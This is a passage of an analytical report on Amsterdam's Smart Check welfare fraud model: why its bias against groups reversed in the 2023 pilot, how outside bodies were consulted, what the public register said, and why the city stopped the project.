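| First model, pre-pilot | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The lack of improvement also weakened the legal case for the model. A neutral-looking method that disadvantages a protected group can be lawful if it is a suitable and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. But Weerts writes that if the method doesn't work, the disadvantage counts as prohibited discrimination. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did, with about the same success, so it would have been hard to defend under this test.

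### Why did the bias reverse?

Lighthouse suggests, plausibly, that the extra investigations happened because the threshold for flagging was too low. The pilot produced many more wrong flags relative to missed cases than the earlier tests had, and the city had trained the model on cases that warranted investigation far more often than ordinary applications do.

Such a difference can have a large effect. Suppose a model flags 60% of investigation-worthy applications and 30% of the others. If half of 1,000 applications are investigation-worthy, it flags 300 correctly and 150 wrongly, so 67% of its flags are correct. If only 10% are investigation-worthy, it flags 60 correctly and 270 wrongly, so only 18% of its flags are correct. It would also flag 330 applications, whereas caseworkers, who flagged about 7%, would have flagged about 70.

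Smart Check's success rate doesn't seem to have fallen nearly that far below the caseworkers'. The evidence about missed cases may also be weaker than it looks, because unflagged applications got a closer look only if staff asked for one. Many misses may therefore have gone unrecorded, which would make wrong flags look like a larger share of the errors than they were.

Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. The city might also have prevented part of the problem by using weights for a different purpose, to make its skewed dataset resemble the real population. Weerts says this can sometimes work, although she thinks a new, randomly selected sample is usually necessary.

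None of this explains why the bias changed direction, and Lighthouse leaves that question open. A general fall in the base rate, the proportion of applications that are investigation-worthy, would probably have shifted the bias against non-Dutch applicants. The first model's base rates were about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. At those rates, if the same share of all applicants in each group is wrongly flagged, the false positive rate, which counts only applicants who are not investigation-worthy, is about a third higher for non-Dutch applicants. If the base rates fell to 5% and 10% and the model otherwise behaved as before, almost all of that difference would appear in the shares of all applicants wrongly flagged, and non-Dutch applicants would be about 25% more likely to be wrongly flagged. In the pilot, Dutch applicants were the ones more likely to be wrongly flagged.

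Overcorrection would fit the direction of the change by nationality, since the weights made the model more likely to flag people who resembled Western applicants in the training data. But the same reweighted model had looked balanced before the pilot. The city may have chosen the weights by checking them against the pre-pilot applications, which would make the model look better on those applications than on any others. Even so, overcorrection does not easily explain the change by gender, because the weights did not adjust for gender and the reweighted model still showed bias against men before it showed bias against women.

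That suggests something changed between the tests. The pre-pilot applications date from the pandemic, and people who applied for welfare in the summer of 2023 may have differed from those earlier applicants in ways that affected their scores. The checks also differed, since experts in the pre-pilot reviewed old applications, while staff in the pilot investigated live ones. The pilot's bias was in the same direction as that of the caseworkers, whose flags had also led to live investigations. Perhaps such investigations more often clear women and Dutch nationals, however they were selected. There is no direct evidence for this, but it would explain why two different ways of selecting people had similar biases.

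Finally, some of the reversal could be chance. The 22% gap between women and men is relative, so its reliability depends on how many people it represents. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a gap at least that large would appear about 16% of the time even if the model treated both equally. If it wrongly flagged 200 men and 244 women, the chance falls to about 1.4%. With groups of this size, the gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the model wrongly flagged more than about 18% of the men. The methodology gives no margin of error.

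Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because most of the gaps reversed. But the gaps are not independent. For example, most people without a Western nationality also lack a Dutch one, so a few unusual months could shift several gaps together.

Running the original model on the pilot applications would help separate these explanations. If it was also biased against women and Dutch nationals, the weights could hardly be the cause. The answer would still be incomplete, because the city doesn't know the truth about applications that nobody investigated.

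## Who was consulted, what was the public told, and why did the city stop?

While building Smart Check, Amsterdam consulted several outside groups. The privacy officials and consultants approved, but the body representing welfare recipients told the city to stop.

### Who was asked

According to the Pulitzer Center, the approvals came from the city's own data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. Çapkurt, a legal scholar at Leiden and vice-chair of the Commission, notes in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (2025) that Deloitte developed the risk model that the national benefits office used until 2020 to select childcare and rent benefit claims for checks. That model disproportionately picked out people on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. Deloitte's record doesn't make its judgment of Smart Check wrong, but its approval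 was unlikely to reassure people who had lived through the benefits scandal.

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, said they wanted to know whether it was "to my advantage or disadvantage". Two more meetings followed. The Council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop some that could introduce bias, such as age. But after six months it stopped cooperating, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all of them was "disproportionate".

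In the later pilot, the model scored 1,582 applications and labelled 408 of them, or 26%, investigation-worthy, Çapkurt reports from the city's evaluation. If 3% of the applications were fraudulent, or about 47, then at least 361 of the 408 flagged applications were not. The city could answer that it aimed to prevent debt, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) points out, and that honest mistakes also cause debt. That is a fair answer to the 3% figure, but it doesn't justify flagging a quarter of applicants when caseworkers had flagged about 7%.

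The Council could change what went into the model but could not decide whether the city used it. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. *Citizen panel*, a later account on the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, presents the Council as an example of successful participation that "provided valuable input". It says that the city eventually discontinued the algorithm but leaves out that the Council had asked it to.

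The city council abolished the Participation Council on 24 January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the consultation system was not working properly, according to the official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The proposal to abolish it dates from two weeks after the city stopped Smart Check, but there is no evidence that the two are connected. Until it had a new system, the city planned to consult organisations that represent benefit recipients, though no bylaw would require it to.

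Elected councillors had even less influence. They learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had set for the pilot to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said that the city council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. Later that year Amsterdam's audit office examined how the city manages algorithms. It advised the mayor and aldermen to make decisions about fairness themselves, and to discuss with the council how certain they needed to be that a system was free of bias. After the pilot had ended, the city accepted this advice in *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023) and promised that high-risk algorithms would go to the mayor and aldermen for approval.

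### What applicants and the public could find out

The city told applicants about Smart Check on the welfare application form and let them refuse to have their data processed by it. Nobody refused. Applicants may not have minded, but they may also have missed the notice or worried that refusing would look suspicious.

When the model flagged an application, an employee worked through a six-question checklist before deciding where to send it. One question was whether the three data points that mattered most to the score clearly pointed to something unlawful. Others concerned the applicant's income, assets and residence status, and whether they lived in supported housing. Staff therefore had some explanation of each flag, but Çapkurt could not tell from the published documents whether applicants received one.

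The highest Dutch court for social security cases lets welfare offices use risk profiling under their general powers of investigation, but the offices must be able to explain to people why they were checked. European privacy law restricts decisions based solely on profiling. Çapkurt thinks Smart Check probably complied with that rule, because employees used their own judgment before anyone was investigated.

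The wider public could read about the system in the register from spring 2023. Development had begun in 2019, so the entry came too late for people to debate whether to build it, which was Cath and Jansen's main complaint about registers.

Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register is fuller than many. It names the sources of the data (the population registry and the application itself) and describes each point at which an employee takes over. It lists a privacy assessment, a human rights assessment and the ethical information sheet, but links only to the first. It doesn't give all 15 data points, the score at which the model flagged someone or the measure of fairness the city chose. The field for technical design repeats a list of three advantages from higher up the page and doesn't give the type of model.

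The entry's worst problem is that these advantages are out of date. In June 2026 it marked Smart Check as out of use, with an end date of September 2023. Yet in the register's automatic English translation, it still said that for almost all sensitive characteristics the model "treats different groups more equally than it does now", and that the model could judge which applications to investigate "better than a staff member". The city wrote these claims before the pilot, when its tests supported them. The entry gave no pilot results and still said the city would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better.

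The city last changed the Smart Check entry at 15:10 on 10 September 2025, after the project had ended. It changed the entries for two other retired systems, for holiday rentals and counting pedestrians, at 15:16 and 15:20 that afternoon, according to the Algorithm Register. An employee was probably updating the status of retired systems without revising the text.

Lighthouse Reports obtained far more through the records request, including several versions of the model, its code and the technical documentation. The city completed an evaluation and a separate bias analysis in December 2023, and Çapkurt cites both, so the outcome was not secret. Linking to them would have largely corrected the register entry.

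### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." A few months later he explained that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias", and that other parties would have "rightly criticized" him. De Koning accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. But he and others on the team did not think this was necessarily a reason to abandon it, and wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it.

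In a letter to the council on 23 January 2024, Groot Wassink described the model more favourably than the journalists did. According to Çapkurt's summary of the letter, the pilot had met one important goal, because the algorithm selected investigation-worthy applications more effectively than the manual process. Lighthouse Reports found that the chance of finding such an application had barely changed. The city stopped the pilot because it could not rule out bias "with certainty".

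Both could be right if they mean different things by effectiveness. A model that flags 26% of applications will find more than three times as many problems as caseworkers who flag 7%, if the same share of flags is correct. It is more effective at finding problems, but it also causes more than three times as many needless checks, and the city had wanted fewer. This is only a possible explanation, and the pilot could not settle the matter because it had no control group.

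Çapkurt also criticises the reason for stopping. She writes that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, so the question is how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise the undesirable kinds. The audit office had asked the city to discuss nearly the same question with the council, and the city had promised to do so in the first half of 2024. The alderman stopped the pilot before that discussion was due.

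The city almost certainly shelved the project in the fall of 2023, although one Lighthouse Reports page says fall 2024. The same page puts the decision "nearly a year" after the reporting began in 2023, and Lighthouse's methodology dates it to late November 2023.

Councillors never learned exactly what Smart Check cost. The city told the reporters that it had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's contract, but said the total was an estimate because existing teams had done much of the work. The projected savings of €2.4 million a year would have covered this in about three months.

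### Was stopping the right decision?

The officials have a good case that the test served its purpose. De Koning said the city wanted to "see if it was going to work". The city measured bias before and after the launch, and stopped when the results were bad. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

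But the pilot involved real applicants, and the Participation Council had warned of the danger more than a year earlier. Van der Vliet said that possible discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" the Council had opposed it. De Zwart, the city's informal adviser, thinks the careful procedure was misleading. In his view, the city used every tool recommended for responsible AI and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

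Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, is uneasy about the decision for a different reason, which is that stopping meant returning to caseworkers who had shown biases of their own. He called it "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Weeks before it stopped the pilot, the city had agreed in its reply to the audit office that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm, and said that a well-designed algorithm can reduce it.

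This objection is a strong reason not to treat the matter as closed, but a weaker reason to have kept the model. If the model and the caseworkers are wrong about equally often when they flag someone, whichever flags far more people does more harm. The model's opponents did not defend the old process either. When the reporters asked van der Vliet about discrimination by caseworkers, she replied that the Council had always said such discrimination existed.

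De Zwart's objection goes beyond this model. He doubts that a government may use data about past behaviour to judge future behaviour that "fundamentally you cannot predict". Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) develops this position and rejects risk profiling in welfare, policing and migration. It argues that no reliable record exists of who has committed fraud, so governments train their models on substitutes, such as unintentional mistakes in applications. They also use old administrative data collected for other purposes. Removing ethnicity or postcode from the data doesn't remove their influence, because housing and spending patterns can stand in for them. To justify such a system, a government would have to show that it brings the social benefit it promises, not just that it performs better than random selection.

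Much of this applies to Smart Check, which learned from subjective labels and used information about housing. The point about prediction applies less, because Smart Check estimated whether an application already submitted needed a closer look, and an investigator could then compare it with bank records. That is easier than predicting whether a person will break the law. A city that can't investigate everyone also has to choose whom to investigate, and a caseworker who finds a form suspicious is making an estimate from past experience too. Random checks would avoid such estimates, though they would probably find fewer errors. Weerts told Cursor that whether governments should use such algorithms at all is "a difficult question", and that it might be better to concentrate on preventing fraud.

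Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that audits algorithms for government ministries, takes a middle position. It accepts profiling welfare recipients under strictly defined conditions, provided the system doesn't use protected characteristics such as gender. Smart Check met that requirement and still produced unequal results, so restricting a system's inputs is not enough to prevent them.

In October 2024 the national data protection authority proposed five broader conditions for profiling by public bodies:

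- they examine and address the risk of discrimination beforehand
- they check regularly whether discrimination occurs anyway
- an employee makes a meaningful assessment before there are any consequences
- a risk label has no other significant effects automatically
- the people concerned can know about the profiling

Smart Check's early tests addressed the first condition, and the kind of check required by the second exposed its problems in the pilot. That December, the government adopted the advice. Çapkurt thinks the advice is too permissive, because the right to private life also requires a sufficiently precise basis in law. She also objects that the government used it to turn down parliament's request for a list of all the government's profiling algorithms.

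IJmker and van der Vliet were more concerned with what the city could have done instead. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have gone to "hire some more people to do personal contact" with residents. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted benefits that kept up with prices, less paperwork and less distrust. The city told the reporters that national law "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". The €535,000 would have come to about €15 for each of the city's 35,000 or so welfare recipients, so the argument for alternatives is more convincing when it is about years of staff attention. De Zwart suggested that the city could build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

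### The city's welfare checks since then

Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center. In a 2024 draft letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink says the city will run a pilot that adds random checks to those prompted by a suspicion. This is a sensible design because random checks show how often each group's cases contain errors, so the city could see whether staff investigate some groups more than those errors justify. The checks would also provide unskewed data, which Smart Check lacked.

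The letter was on a council committee's agenda for 5 December 2024, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Annotatie voor wethouder Van Buren* (2024). It is unclear whether the city has since carried out the random checks or finished the report.

The safeguards that Gemeente Amsterdam describes in the letter don't fill this gap. A second employee checks every decision on a welfare application, but that doesn't correct a biased choice of whom to investigate. Complaints are unlikely to reveal this bias either, because applicants under investigation can't see who wasn't investigated. Between 2021 and 2023, the city received 301 complaints about how staff treated people. Since 2020 it had recorded only four whose description included the word "discrimination". The city also promises in the letter to distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and honest mistakes and to lower fines, which partly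 does what van der Vliet wanted.

In March 2025, Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, said of using AI to evaluate welfare applicants: "We're not going to do that anymore." The register contains no sign that Amsterdam has reversed this decision, but the city does use other algorithms to handle requests for financial help. Since July 2025, one has selected the requests for municipal tax relief that qualify, with an employee making the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* entry. Another compares self-employed people's benefit applications with other data sources. If the answers match and the applicant expects to earn enough again within six months, it grants the benefit automatically, which happens in about 5% of cases, according to its Algorithm Register entry.

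Neither entry describes a system that, like Smart Check, learns from past investigations whom to suspect. But the distinction is less clear than Bodaar's statement suggests. In 2023 the audit office concluded that the tool for self-employed applicants was a form of profiling, while the city maintained that it was not. Çapkurt reports that the auditors suggested such disagreements may arise because officials and suppliers would rather not have their algorithms associated with the word "profiling".
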